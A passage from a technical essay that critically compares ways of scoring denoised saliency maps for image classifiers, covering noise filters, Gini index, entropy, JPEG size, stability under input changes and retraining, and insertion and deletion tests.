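| Raw gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 → 0.36 | −0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |

Most scores improved, but Integrated Gradients got worse on ConvNeXt, so the improvement was less consistent than Muzellec and colleagues claim. SmoothGrad gained the most on ResNet50, so averaging over noisy copies of the input had evidently left a lot of spatial noise.

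The test does not reward smoothness alone. Random maps with a single soft blob scored −0.018, while maps with the same values scattered over the image scored 0.041. This comparison doesn't cover smooth maps that happen to lie on the object, which could score well without closely reflecting the model.

The score also depends on when the filter is applied. On ResNet50, SmoothGrad scored 0.37 when the gradients were filtered, but 0.32 when the finished map was filtered. With signed values and the same cut-off, the order would make no difference, because filtering an average gives the same result as averaging filtered maps. Taking absolute values makes the order matter. For example, filtering the row 1, −1, 1, −1 first removes everything, whereas taking absolute values first gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which the filter does not change.

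Squaring has the same effect as taking absolute values here, which may be why SmoothGrad-Squared gained nothing from the filter on ResNet50. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain its smooth maps differently, using frequencies along pixel values. Differentiation amplifies fast fluctuations in the model's output and averaging over noisy copies suppresses them, so the combination favours a middle band of frequencies. More noise moves this band towards lower frequencies. This is correct for signed SmoothGrad. For SmoothGrad-Squared, they derive a similar band, in which the power at frequency $\omega$ gets the weight

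$$\omega^2 e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$$

The function $x+0.1\sin(50x)$ contradicts this formula. With $\sigma=0.1$, the exponential factor for the ripple is $e^{-50}$, so the ripple should have practically no effect. But the average squared derivative is 13.5 at every $x$, and the ripple accounts for 12.5 of that because, as with absolute values, it doesn't cancel. SmoothGrad-Squared can therefore produce a map that looks smooth but whose values still consist mostly of the fluctuation that SmoothGrad removes.

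## Do sparsity, entropy and file size measure noise?

Immerkær's filter and the power spectrum both depend on where the attribution values are in the map. Many papers on denoising also report a simpler property, concentration, which is how much of the total attribution falls in a few pixels. The idea is that speckle spreads small amounts of attribution over many pixels that have little to do with the decision, so removing it should leave the attribution in fewer places.

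### The Gini index and two kinds of entropy

Economists use the Gini index to measure income inequality. Chalasani and colleagues proposed it for saliency maps in 2020, according to Bhusal and colleagues, to encourage explanations that focus on a small set of discriminative features. With the absolute attribution values sorted from the smallest, $a_{(1)}$, to the largest, $a_{(N)}$, the index is:

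$$G=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N}(2k-N-1)\,a_{(k)}}{N\sum_{k=1}^{N}a_{(k)}}$$

The Gini index is 0 if all pixels have the same value and close to 1 if a single pixel has all the attribution. For the four-pixel map (1, 1, 0, 0), the sorted values are 0, 0, 1, 1 and their weights are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The weighted sum is 4, and dividing it by the number of pixels times the sum of the values, 4 × 2 = 8, gives an index of 0.5.

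Another measure is the entropy of fractional contributions, which Myana and colleagues take from work by Bhatt and colleagues (2020). It treats each pixel's share of the total attribution, $p_i$, as a probability:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\ln p_i$$

This is 1 if the shares are equal and 0 if one pixel has everything, so a lower value means a more concentrated map.

Histogram entropy is computed from the number of pixels at each of the 256 grey levels in the displayed map, not from the shares. If a fraction $q_\ell$ of the pixels has grey level $\ell$, the entropy is $-\sum_\ell q_\ell\log_2 q_\ell$, which ranges from 0 to 8 bits. A background with little noise puts most pixels at the same grey level, which lowers the entropy.

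| Four-pixel map | Gini index | Entropy of contributions | Histogram entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 2 bits |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.81 bits |

The maps (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) get the same scores because none of the formulas uses a pixel's position. For the same reason, shuffling the pixels of a clean, full-sized map of a gazelle turns it into speckle but leaves all three scores unchanged.

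The measures also conflict with each other. The constant map gets the worst possible score on the first two measures and the best possible score on histogram entropy. The smooth ramp has the highest histogram entropy in the table, although it has no speckle.

### Removing speckle can move the Gini index either way

Suppose a map of 100 pixels has an object covering 20 pixels with the value 4. In the background, 40 pixels have the value 0 and 40 have the value 2, scattered as speckle. The map's Gini index is 0.5. Two methods each remove all the speckle. One sets the whole background to 0, which raises the index to 0.8. The other sets the background to its average of 1, which lowers the index to 0.3.

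Averaging over noisy copies makes signed values cancel towards 0 and absolute values settle at their average. The Gini index may therefore depend more on how a method treats signs than on how much speckle it removes.

Squaring a saliency map changes its Gini index without removing any noise. The absolute values of independent Gaussian noise have a Gini index of about 0.41. Squaring them raises the index to 0.64 but leaves every pixel's position and rank unchanged. Methods that square the gradient, such as IDGI and SmoothGrad-Squared, can therefore score as sparser in any comparison because of the squaring alone.

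### Compressed file size

File size does depend on how the pixels are arranged. JPEG encodes each 8 × 8 block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns. A speckled block needs many more patterns than a smooth one, so shuffling the pixels of a smooth map makes its file larger.

Myana and colleagues save each map as a JPEG at quality 90 and divide the file size by the size of the uncompressed map. They use this ratio as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the map. They also measure how much the map changes when it is compressed and reopened, since JPEG discards some fine detail.

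Real detail also increases file size. Myana and colleagues point out that a map with sharp object boundaries may compress less well than a blurred one without being noisier. A faithful map of leaf veins would therefore score badly on file size, as it would with Immerkær's filter.

File size also depends on how the program converts the map to grey levels. An unclipped outlier, which hid the speckle in the earlier example, makes the file smaller. Dividing the file size by that of a shuffled copy would correct for part of this, because both files contain the same grey levels. The ratio would show how much the arrangement of the pixels helps compression, but a map with fine detail would still score worse.

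### AdaptGrad's sparseness scores

Zhou and colleagues used concentration to evaluate AdaptGrad, the method that gives each pixel its own noise level to keep the noisy copies within the valid range. Their sparseness score follows Chalasani and colleagues, and they count a higher value as better. These are the scores on ImageNet photographs:

| Map | VGG16 | InceptionV3 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
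| Raw gradient | 0.542 | 0.555 | 0.563 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.533 | 0.542 | 0.554 |
| AdaptGrad | 0.561 | 0.562 | 0.566 |

SmoothGrad scores lower on sparseness than the raw gradient on all three networks. Treating lower sparseness as more noise would contradict both how the maps look and SmoothGrad's lower expected frequency on the networks in the previous section. More likely, the score falls because averaging shrinks the few extreme values that make the raw gradient so unequal.

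Zhou and colleagues also combined SmoothGrad and AdaptGrad with Gradient × Input, NoiseGrad, and Integrated Gradients with a black or a white baseline. Including the plain gradient, they made 15 comparisons across the three networks. AdaptGrad was sparser than SmoothGrad in all 15 and sparser than the unsmoothed map in 14. SmoothGrad was less sparse than the unsmoothed map in 11.

AdaptGrad's lead is consistent, but it could come from uneven smoothing. At the recommended setting, the added noise ranges from zero for a black or white pixel to about 22% of the pixel range for a mid-grey one, so very dark and very bright regions are probably smoothed less. This could make the attribution values more unequal whether or not the map is cleaner. In a map of pure Gaussian noise, halving the noise in half of the pixels raises the Gini index from 0.41 to 0.45, a larger difference than AdaptGrad's lead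 over SmoothGrad in the table (0.01 to 0.03).

A second score, information level, covers only the versions based on Integrated Gradients, where AdaptGrad beat SmoothGrad in five of six cases. Zhou and colleagues describe this score as the entropy of the saliency map and treat higher values as better, whereas Myana and colleagues treat lower entropy as a sign of concentration. If both groups mean the entropy of the map's own values, a change that improves a map's score in one paper worsens it in the other. Zhou and colleagues also caution that such scores evaluate explanations only indirectly.

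### Six methods on six networks

The appendix to the ERIG paper has the most direct comparison between concentration and noise. Myana and colleagues computed their noise scores and five concentration measures for the same maps. These are the results for ResNet101. LINV-C is the score based on Immerkær's filter, and higher values mean less estimated noise.

| Method | LINV-C | Gini index | Entropy of contributions | Histogram entropy | JPEG ratio |
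|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 6.6 | 0.699 | 0.998 | 5.94 | 0.396 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 6.6 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 5.67 | 0.387 |
| Guided IG | 8.0 | 0.804 | 0.998 | 4.60 | 0.327 |
| IDGI | 9.4 | 0.835 | 0.891 | 4.53 | 0.279 |
| SmoothGrad | 10.1 | 0.600 | 0.997 | 6.68 | 0.493 |
| ERIG | 16.8 | 0.747 | 0.875 | 4.23 | 0.267 |

SmoothGrad has the second-best noise score, but the lowest Gini index and the largest file. On all six networks, its noise score is better than that of Integrated Gradients, but its histogram entropy and JPEG ratio are worse.

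This doesn't show which measure describes SmoothGrad correctly. LINV rises when the values in a map shrink, so some of SmoothGrad's advantage may only reflect scale. Scale doesn't affect the Gini index, but the index can't detect speckle because it ignores how pixels are arranged. JPEG file size does depend on arrangement, so SmoothGrad's larger file is harder to dismiss. It could mean that SmoothGrad's maps contain more speckle, more real detail, or just fewer extreme values, which would leave more grey levels for the rest of the map.

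Across all 36 combinations of method and network, the rank correlation between LINV-C and each of the five concentration measures ranged from 0.36 for the Gini index to 0.66 for the entropy of contributions. Without ERIG, the range was 0.27 to 0.43. The moderate agreement therefore depended partly on ERIG, which did well on most of the measures.

The concentration measures also rank the methods differently. ERIG has the lowest entropy of both kinds on every network, but IDGI has the highest Gini index on five of the six. Myana and colleagues explain that IDGI produces a few isolated, extremely large values surrounded by fine variation, and that the large values raise the Gini index. IDGI also overlapped least with the object on every network, so if the network was using the object, IDGI's highly concentrated attribution was mostly in the wrong place.

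The entropy of contributions may also depend on whether a method can give negative attribution values, a problem Myana and colleagues don't discuss. On every network, four of the methods score between 0.996 and 0.999, and only IDGI and ERIG are clearly lower. Those two use weights that are never negative, while the other four can give negative values. The entropy is calculated from the displayed grey levels. If the lowest value is shown as black and the highest as white, a pixel with no attribution is black in a map without negative values, but may be mid-grey in a map with both positive and negative values.

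This strongly affects the entropy. Suppose one pixel has the value 1, another has −1, and the remaining 50,174 are zero. The map is extremely concentrated, but its entropy is nearly 1 because almost every pixel is mid-grey and so has almost the same share. The gap between the two groups may therefore reflect the sign of the values rather than their concentration. Taking absolute values before computing the shares would avoid this.

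### Sparsity after adversarial training

Adversarial training makes raw gradients sparser, and we can see why in a linear model, where the gradient is just the weights. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ can lower the score $\sum_i w_i x_i$ by at most $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Training the model to resist the attack therefore penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to push many of them to zero.

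Bhusal and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 test images per data set, all of which every network classified correctly. As in their user study, they compared normal training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with blurred feature maps. The table shows the Gini index of the raw gradient.

| Data set | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
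| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Imagenette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The gain on Imagenette is about a tenth of that on the other two datasets. This may be because the training attacks on Imagenette were much weaker, with a limit of 1/255 per pixel instead of 0.1.

Blurring hardly changed the Gini index, but participants in the user study preferred the maps from the blurred network to those from adversarial training alone, which some called "sharper but incomplete". They evidently saw a difference that the Gini index did not reflect.

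Sparser maps were not more stable in every respect, either. Adversarial training made the maps change more relative to changes in the network's class scores, and blurring partly reversed this. Blurring with a mean or median filter mostly kept the Gini index within 0.02 of its value with adversarial training alone, but the median filter raised it from 0.53 to 0.58 on Imagenette.

### When concentration is a fair goal

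Concentration can be useful in itself. A doctor who has to check every highlighted spot on a scan has less work with three spots than with three hundred. If two maps are equally faithful, the more concentrated one is easier to use, so the Gini index is a reasonable way to choose between them.

A sparse map is wrong if the model uses a lot of the image. The network that told huskies from wolves by the background relied on large areas of snow, so a faithful map of it would have a fairly low Gini index. A method that reduced the snow to a few bright dots would raise the index but make the map a worse explanation of the network.

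An experiment in *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) shows that sparsity can improve while other measures get worse. FRInGe is a version of Integrated Gradients that moves the image along a path on which the network's prediction gradually approaches equal probabilities for all classes. It also penalises rough changes to the image. Without these penalties, the map in the paper's example was finely speckled. On all six networks tested, the Gini index was higher (0.785 instead of 0.706 on ResNet-18), but insertion and deletion scores were worse. Martino and Tschiatschek tuned the two versions separately, so the penalties may not account for the whole difference.

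They report the Gini index only as a description of the map, which seems the right use for it. Even then, values are comparable only if they were computed in the same way. Martino and Tschiatschek, who use the absolute values of all three colour channels separately, report a Gini index of 0.620 for Integrated Gradients on ResNet101. Myana and colleagues, who use a version of the map prepared for display, report 0.699 in the ERIG paper. The difference of 0.08 is several times AdaptGrad's lead over SmoothGrad.

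## Does the map stay the same when it is computed again?

Noise, frequency and concentration scores each use a single map, so they don't measure how much the map would change if someone computed it again with different random numbers, from a slightly different photograph, or after retraining the network. A map can be stable under one of these changes but not another.

### Drawing new noise

The function $x+0.1\sin(50x)$ shows how large SmoothGrad's sampling error can be. With $\sigma=0.1$, the slopes at the random copies have a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the average over $n$ copies has a standard deviation of about $3.5/\sqrt{n}$. The smoothed slope is 1, so the last column also gives the ratio of signal to noise.

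| Copies | Typical error | Smoothed slope divided by error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1,250 | 0.1 | 10 |

With 10 copies, about 19% of runs get even the sign wrong. With 50 copies, about 2% do.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves a general version of this rule. The number of copies that guarantees a given error grows with the square of the ratio of the largest gradient to that error, but only with the logarithm of the number of input values. Going from 1,000 input values to 150,528 increases the number of copies by only about half (for a 5% risk of exceeding the given error). In the paper's experiments, SmoothGrad needed far fewer copies than the theory predicts, and fewer still at low noise levels. The same is true of the example. At $x=0$ with $\sigma=0.01$, 50 copies leave an error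 of only 0.11. But the slope they estimate is 5.41 instead of 1, so lowering the noise reduces the number of copies needed but also changes the map.

To measure sampling error on a real network, one can run SmoothGrad several times with new noise and compute the mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$ of each pixel's attribution value across the runs. A single run is enough for an estimate if one keeps the individual gradients:

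$$\mathrm{SNR}_i=\frac{|m_i|}{s_i}\approx\frac{\sqrt{n}\,|\bar g_i|}{\sqrt{V_i}}$$

Here $\bar g_i$ is the pixel's SmoothGrad value and $V_i$ is its VarGrad value. If a pixel's four gradients are 3, −1, 3 and −1, their average is 1 and their variance is 4, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 1. Another run could easily give an average near 0 or 2.

This calculation needs signed values. If a pixel's true value is zero, its signed average over many runs is close to zero, and so is the ratio. After taking absolute values, the same pixel has a ratio of about 1.3, because the errors no longer cancel. A pixel that doesn't matter has a low ratio however many copies one uses, so a low ratio doesn't mean that the pixel's value is badly estimated. Reporting $s_i$ as well, relative to the map's typical brightness, is therefore useful.

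### Changing the image slightly

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define maximum sensitivity as the largest change in the map $\Phi$ when the image moves by at most $r$:

$$\mathrm{MS}=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\|$$

The double bars around a map mean its length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Researchers can't check every possible $x'$, so they try random ones and keep the largest change.

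The local Lipschitz estimate, which *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) introduced for explanations, divides the change in the map by the change in the image. Relative input stability, from *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022), first turns both changes into proportions:

$$\mathrm{LLC}=\max\frac{\|\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|},\qquad \mathrm{RIS}=\max\frac{\|\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\|\,/\,\|\Phi(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|\,/\,\|x\|}$$

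Lower is better for all three. Suppose one method's map has length 10 and changes by 2, while another's has length 1 and changes by 0.5. The second method has the lower maximum sensitivity, but the first has the better relative stability because its map changed by only 20%, compared with 50% for the second.

None of the measures has a natural threshold for passing. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* uses its estimate only to compare methods, because what counts as a reasonable value depends on the purpose of the explanation. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* considers only altered images that the model assigns to the same class as the original, which is sensible because a map ought to change when the prediction does.

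### Why smoothing wins by construction

SmoothGrad averages gradients over a cloud of images around $x$. If $x'$ is close to $x$, the two clouds overlap almost completely, so the averages must be similar. In the example, moving $x$ from 0 to 0.063 changes the raw slope from 6 to −4 but changes the smoothed slope by less than 0.0001.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* gives a limit on how fast the smoothed gradient can change. If no gradient is longer than $G$ and the noise level is $\sigma$, the limit is $G/(2\sigma)$ per unit of distance, regardless of the number of pixels. The constant seems slightly too small. For $|x|$ with $\sigma=0.1$, the limit allows a change of at most 0.25 between $x=0$ and $x=0.05$, but the smoothed slope rises from 0 to 0.38. Replacing the 1/2 with $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, fixes this. With either constant,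 doubling the noise level halves the limit.

The limit applies to the average over infinitely many copies. With 50 copies, two runs of the one-dimensional example typically differ by 0.7 even when $x$ is unchanged. A test that draws new noise for each altered image therefore measures sampling error as well as sensitivity. The local Lipschitz estimate then divides that error by a distance that may be tiny. Papers should say whether they reused the same noise.

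A map that gives every pixel the same value for every image is perfectly stable on all three measures. Yeh and colleagues call this optimum "vacuous", so they pair sensitivity with infidelity, the error in using a map to predict changes in the model's output. They found that moderate smoothing often improves both.

In practice, averaging over noisy images may help less than the theory suggests. Bykov and colleagues measured maximum sensitivity on a small network that classified handwritten digits pasted onto photographs. It was 0.076 for the raw gradient and 0.059 for SmoothGrad. NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the weights, reached 0.022, and adding noise to both the weights and the image gave 0.015. Adding noise to the weights therefore steadied the map against changes in the image more than adding noise to the image did. However, they didn't report sensitivity relative to the size of the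 attribution values, so part of the gain could come from those values being smaller.

### How dividing by the map's length reverses the order

Myana and colleagues computed all three measures on 100 ImageNet images. For each image, they drew 50 random alterations that changed every input value by at most 0.1. These are the results for ResNet101:

| Method | Maximum sensitivity | Local Lipschitz estimate | Relative input stability |
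|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.687 | 0.0307 | 30.3 |
| Guided IG | 0.372 | 0.0166 | 88.4 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.0078 | 12.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 0.0062 | 102.3 |
| IDGI | 0.010 | 0.0004 | 18.7 |
| ERIG | 0.00009 | 0.000004 | 1.1 |

The second column adds almost no information to the first. Random changes to 150,528 input values nearly always have a total length close to 22.4, so the local Lipschitz estimate is approximately the maximum sensitivity divided by 22.4.

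SmoothGrad's map changes about five times less than that of Integrated Gradients in absolute terms, but its relative change is 3.4 times larger. The SmoothGrad map's norm must therefore be about 17 times smaller, so its small absolute change reflects the size of its values more than its stability. The relative measure is fairer here because the two methods produce values in different units.

Even so, a score of 102 is strange. After standard preprocessing, a photograph of this size has a length of about 390, so each alteration changes it by roughly 6%. A score of 102 therefore means the map changed by nearly six times its own length. Two maps of equal length can differ by at most twice that length, when one is the negative of the other, so on at least some images the new map must have been about five times as long as the old one.

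Saturation is one possible cause. If a map is computed from a probability near 1, its gradients are tiny, and a drop from 0.999 to 0.99 can make them ten times larger without changing their pattern. Integrated Gradients is less affected because its values must add up to the change in output. Relative stability can't distinguish a change in brightness from a change in pattern, but the cosine similarity between the two maps could, since it ignores their overall magnitudes.

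The reversal doesn't occur for every network. Myana and colleagues tested six networks on ImageNet and five on Oxford-IIIT Pet, a set of cat and dog photographs. SmoothGrad beat Integrated Gradients on maximum sensitivity for all eleven, but on relative stability for only six. Whether SmoothGrad is more stable than Integrated Gradients therefore depends on both the measure and the network.

ERIG, their own method, leads on all three measures in the table. Its maximum sensitivity is about 8,000 times lower than Integrated Gradients', but its relative score is only 28 times lower. That is still a clear lead, but ERIG's nearly uniform background could explain some of it, because the background adds to the map's length without changing. As with the noise scores, subtracting each map's average first would remove this advantage. On a vision transformer, one of the Oxford-IIIT Pet networks, ERIG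 had the lowest maximum sensitivity of the six methods but the worst relative stability. Their headline figure for ImageNet, a 55-fold average improvement over the next-best method, combines all three measures, so it counts nearly the same scale-dependent result twice.

### Searching for the worst change

Fifty random alterations are very few for an image with 150,528 values, so Myana and colleagues also used gradient ascent, changing the image step by step to make its map as different as possible while keeping the predicted class. This search showed that random testing had missed most of the instability. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet101, the largest change found in the map rose from 0.687 to 2.04, and the relative score rose from 30 to 117.

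The search isn't guaranteed to find the worst case either. For ERIG on the same network, it found a relative score of 1.03, slightly below the 1.07 from random alterations. The search also didn't include SmoothGrad, so it doesn't show how deliberate alterations affect SmoothGrad's maps.

Another measure, which *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* calls relative output stability, compares the change in the map with the change in the model's class scores. A higher score means a less stable map. Bhusal and colleagues found adversarially trained networks less stable on this measure. Adversarial training raised the raw gradient's score from 11.0 to 13.1 on FMNIST and from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10, and blurring lowered it to 11.8 and 2.54. However, adversarial training made the maps more similar to each other when the researchers added noise to the image.

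These results needn't conflict. Adversarial training makes a network's output change less, and relative output stability divides the change in the map by the change in the output. If the map changes half as much but the class scores change only a third as much, relative output stability gets 50% worse.

### Training the network again

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes sensitivity to changes in the input from sensitivity to changes in the model. Retraining is a large change to the model, even when accuracy stays almost the same.

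In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (CVPR 2023), Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand measured how much saliency maps change when a network is retrained. They trained 30 networks of the same design on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training images. For each test image, they computed one map per network and took the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ at every pixel. Their signal-to-noise ratio for the image is $\|\mu\|/\|s\|$. Unrelated signed maps from 30 networks would score about 0.18 rather than zero, because they don't cancel perfectly when averaged.

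| Map | CIFAR-10: VGG19 | CIFAR-10: ResNet18 | CIFAR-10: ResNet101 | Imagenette: VGG19 | Imagenette: ResNet18 | Imagenette: ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.82 | 1.59 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

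For the raw gradient, the variation between networks is about twice as large as what they share. The ResNet18 networks on Imagenette all had validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, so the variation doesn't come from a few badly trained networks.

SmoothGrad did little to reduce this variation, so a map can look much cleaner and still depend just as heavily on the training run. Adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients raised the ratio on CIFAR-10 but left it the same or lower on Imagenette. The comparison is rough because the SmoothGrad figures come from only 50 images per data set, and Woerl and colleagues didn't test SmoothGrad on the raw gradient.

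Grad-CAM's lead may be partly artificial. It normally sets negative values to zero, so they can't cancel positive ones in the average. Random noise treated this way scores about 0.7, more than any raw gradient in the table. Grad-CAM's scores above 2 are much too high for this to explain them fully.

When Woerl and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks from identical starting weights, so that only the random choices during training differed, the ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83. If the average map stayed equally strong, about 70% of the variance remained, so fixing the starting weights doesn't make a map reproducible. In further tests on FMNIST, the ratio rose with network width and fell with depth and nonlinear layers.

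Averaging the maps of several networks works better. The variation falls by the square root of the number of networks, so 30 networks raise the ratio about 5.5-fold and 50 raise it about 7-fold. For the raw gradient of ResNet101, averaging 30 networks raises the ratio from 0.44 to about 2.4, but it requires training 30 networks instead of one.

### Noise in the explanation or a difference between models?

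Suppose two pixels have the same value in every training image. One training run might produce the model $f=x_1$ and another the model $f=x_2$. They make identical predictions on any image where the two pixels match, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If half of all runs produce each model, the average map is (0.5, 0.5) and the signal-to-noise ratio is 1, even though each map is correct for its own model.

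Neighbouring pixels in photographs are rarely identical, but they are often so similar that training only partly determines which of them a network relies on. This fits the finding by Bordt and colleagues that raw gradients point largely away from the surface of real images, in directions where the training data barely constrain them. Some of the variation between networks may therefore reflect real differences in how they would respond to images they will never be given.

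Woerl and colleagues looked through many maps and concluded that the networks partly focus on different features of the same class, with varying amounts of background noise. In one example, the areas that two networks highlighted on a golf ball barely overlapped with the average map. The researchers picked these examples by hand for their variability, so the examples show that large differences occur but not how often.

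A cross-test could show how much of the variation between maps reflects differences in the features the networks use. The test would alter the pixels that network A's map highlights and measure the effect on both A and B, then do the same with B's map. If the maps reflect differences between the networks, each map should predict its own network's response better than it predicts the other network's. If it doesn't, the differences between the maps reflect little of what each network uses, at least for changes of that size.

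Whether to average maps across networks depends on what the map is for. Averaging suits people who want to learn about the data, as Woerl and colleagues do, because a map from a single network can miss features that would appear in maps from other networks. Averaging doesn't remove the influence of the architecture, which all 30 networks share.

Someone who needs to know why a particular network made a mistake should not average its map with those of other networks. In the two-pixel example, the averaged map (0.5, 0.5) is wrong about both models, but it is the exact gradient of a model that averages their outputs. A hospital that wants a map that is both reproducible and faithful could therefore also average the 30 networks' outputs to make its predictions.

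## Do denoised maps still rank the pixels the model uses?

A map can be smooth, concentrated and stable while highlighting pixels that hardly affect the output. To check for this, evaluators alter the highlighted pixels and record how the model's output changes. This is closer to a test of faithfulness than any score computed from the map alone, but the result depends heavily on what replaces the pixels.

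### Insertion and deletion

Both tests sort the pixels from the highest attribution value to the lowest. Deletion replaces them in that order with a fill, such as black, grey or a blurred copy of the image. Insertion starts from the fill and restores the original pixels in the same order. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the two sequences of images with a mask $M_k$ that is 1 at the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and 0 elsewhere. For an image $x$ and a fill $r$:

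$$x_{\mathrm{del}}^{(k)}=x\odot(1-M_k)+r\odot M_k,\qquad x_{\mathrm{ins}}^{(k)}=x\odot M_k+r\odot(1-M_k)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Each score is the average probability $f$ of the explained class over all $N$ steps:

$$\mathrm{Del}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}f\big(x_{\mathrm{del}}^{(k)}\big),\qquad \mathrm{Ins}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}f\big(x_{\mathrm{ins}}^{(k)}\big)$$

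If the model uses the highest-ranked pixels, the probability falls early in deletion and rises early in insertion. A good map therefore has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

The insertion and deletion tests can disagree when an image contains the same evidence twice. Suppose a photograph has four regions. A and B each show a gazelle, and C and D show grass. The network gives "gazelle" a probability of 0.9 when at least one gazelle is visible and 0.1 otherwise. One map ranks the regions A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D. Both get an insertion score of 0.9, because A alone is enough. Their deletion scores are 0.3 and 0.5, because the second ranking keeps gazelle B visible for longer.

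Something similar may have happened in the ERIG experiments. When Myana and colleagues lowered ERIG's temperature along the path, its insertion score on ResNet101 improved from 0.489 to 0.535, but its deletion score worsened from 0.327 to 0.673. A map that highlights a few pixels sufficient for the prediction but misses the rest of the evidence would produce this pattern. Reporting only the insertion score would have made the change look like an improvement.

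### Accuracy information curves

The accuracy information curve (AIC) method also restores pixels in order, starting from a blurred image. The vertical axis shows the share of images that the network classifies correctly. The horizontal axis shows how much information the partly restored image contains, whereas insertion counts restored pixels. Myana and colleagues measure this information with MS-SSIM, a score for how closely two images match in structure at several scales. The area under the curve is the score, and higher is better.

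Measuring information instead of counting pixels matters for denoising because a thousand scattered pixels and a patch of a thousand pixels reveal different amounts about an image. The curve should show this difference, though that depends on how well MS-SSIM captures the information the network can use.

AIC can also conflict with the other two tests. Myana and colleagues tried twelve baselines for ERIG on EVA-02. Shuffling windows of the image gave the best AIC (0.913 vs. 0.891 for a black baseline) but the worst insertion (0.549 vs. 0.591) and deletion (0.659 vs. 0.537) scores.

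### Noise that leaves the order unchanged

All three scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so multiplying a map by 0.1 or adding a constant to it doesn't change them. This avoids the problem of scale that affects LINV, but it also means the scores are unaffected by noise too small to change the order. For example, the maps (10, 6, 3, 0) and (10, 9.9, 9.8, 9.7) get identical scores, although they would look very different on a common scale.

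On ResNet101, ERIG and IDGI have nearly the same insertion scores (0.489 and 0.492) and deletion scores (0.327 and 0.321), although ERIG's LINV-C is 7.4 points higher. Myana and colleagues point out that insertion and deletion tests can't detect differences in magnitude. The formulas suggest a simpler reason for the similar scores. At each step on the path, both methods give larger weights to pixels with larger squared gradients, so they rank the pixels identically. Their final maps can rank pixels differently only because the methods combine the steps differently.

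Noise can also affect the test too much. If 40,000 background pixels have attribution values between 0 and 0.001, the differences are invisible on screen, but they determine the order in which the test removes most of the image. Maps with many exact zeros have a related problem, because the program has to break the ties in some arbitrary order, perhaps from left to right.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, saw a similar effect with SEAMS, their method for finding a small set of pixels that preserves the model's output. Running the optimisation longer made the maps sparser, but the score for keeping only the top 10% of pixels fell from 79.6 to 73.1. They attribute the drop to sparser maps ranking fewer pixels, while the test always keeps the same number.

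Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) adjusts insertion and deletion to take account of the attribution magnitudes as well. It compares the change in the model's output at each step with the share of the total attribution removed or restored so far. In Martino and Tschiatschek's tests on six ImageNet networks, FRInGe's clearest gain was in MAS, while it was only competitive on the ordinary insertion and deletion curves. A method can therefore improve its MAS score through better-proportioned values without ranking the pixels much better.

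### Scattered pixels, connected patches and the fill

Removing 2,500 pixels from a 224 × 224 image removes 5% of it, but the amount of artificial edge this creates depends on how the pixels are arranged. If they form a 50 × 50 square, the border between the fill and the photograph is 200 pixel sides long. If they are isolated dots, each has four sides, so the border is 10,000 pixel sides long, fifty times as much.

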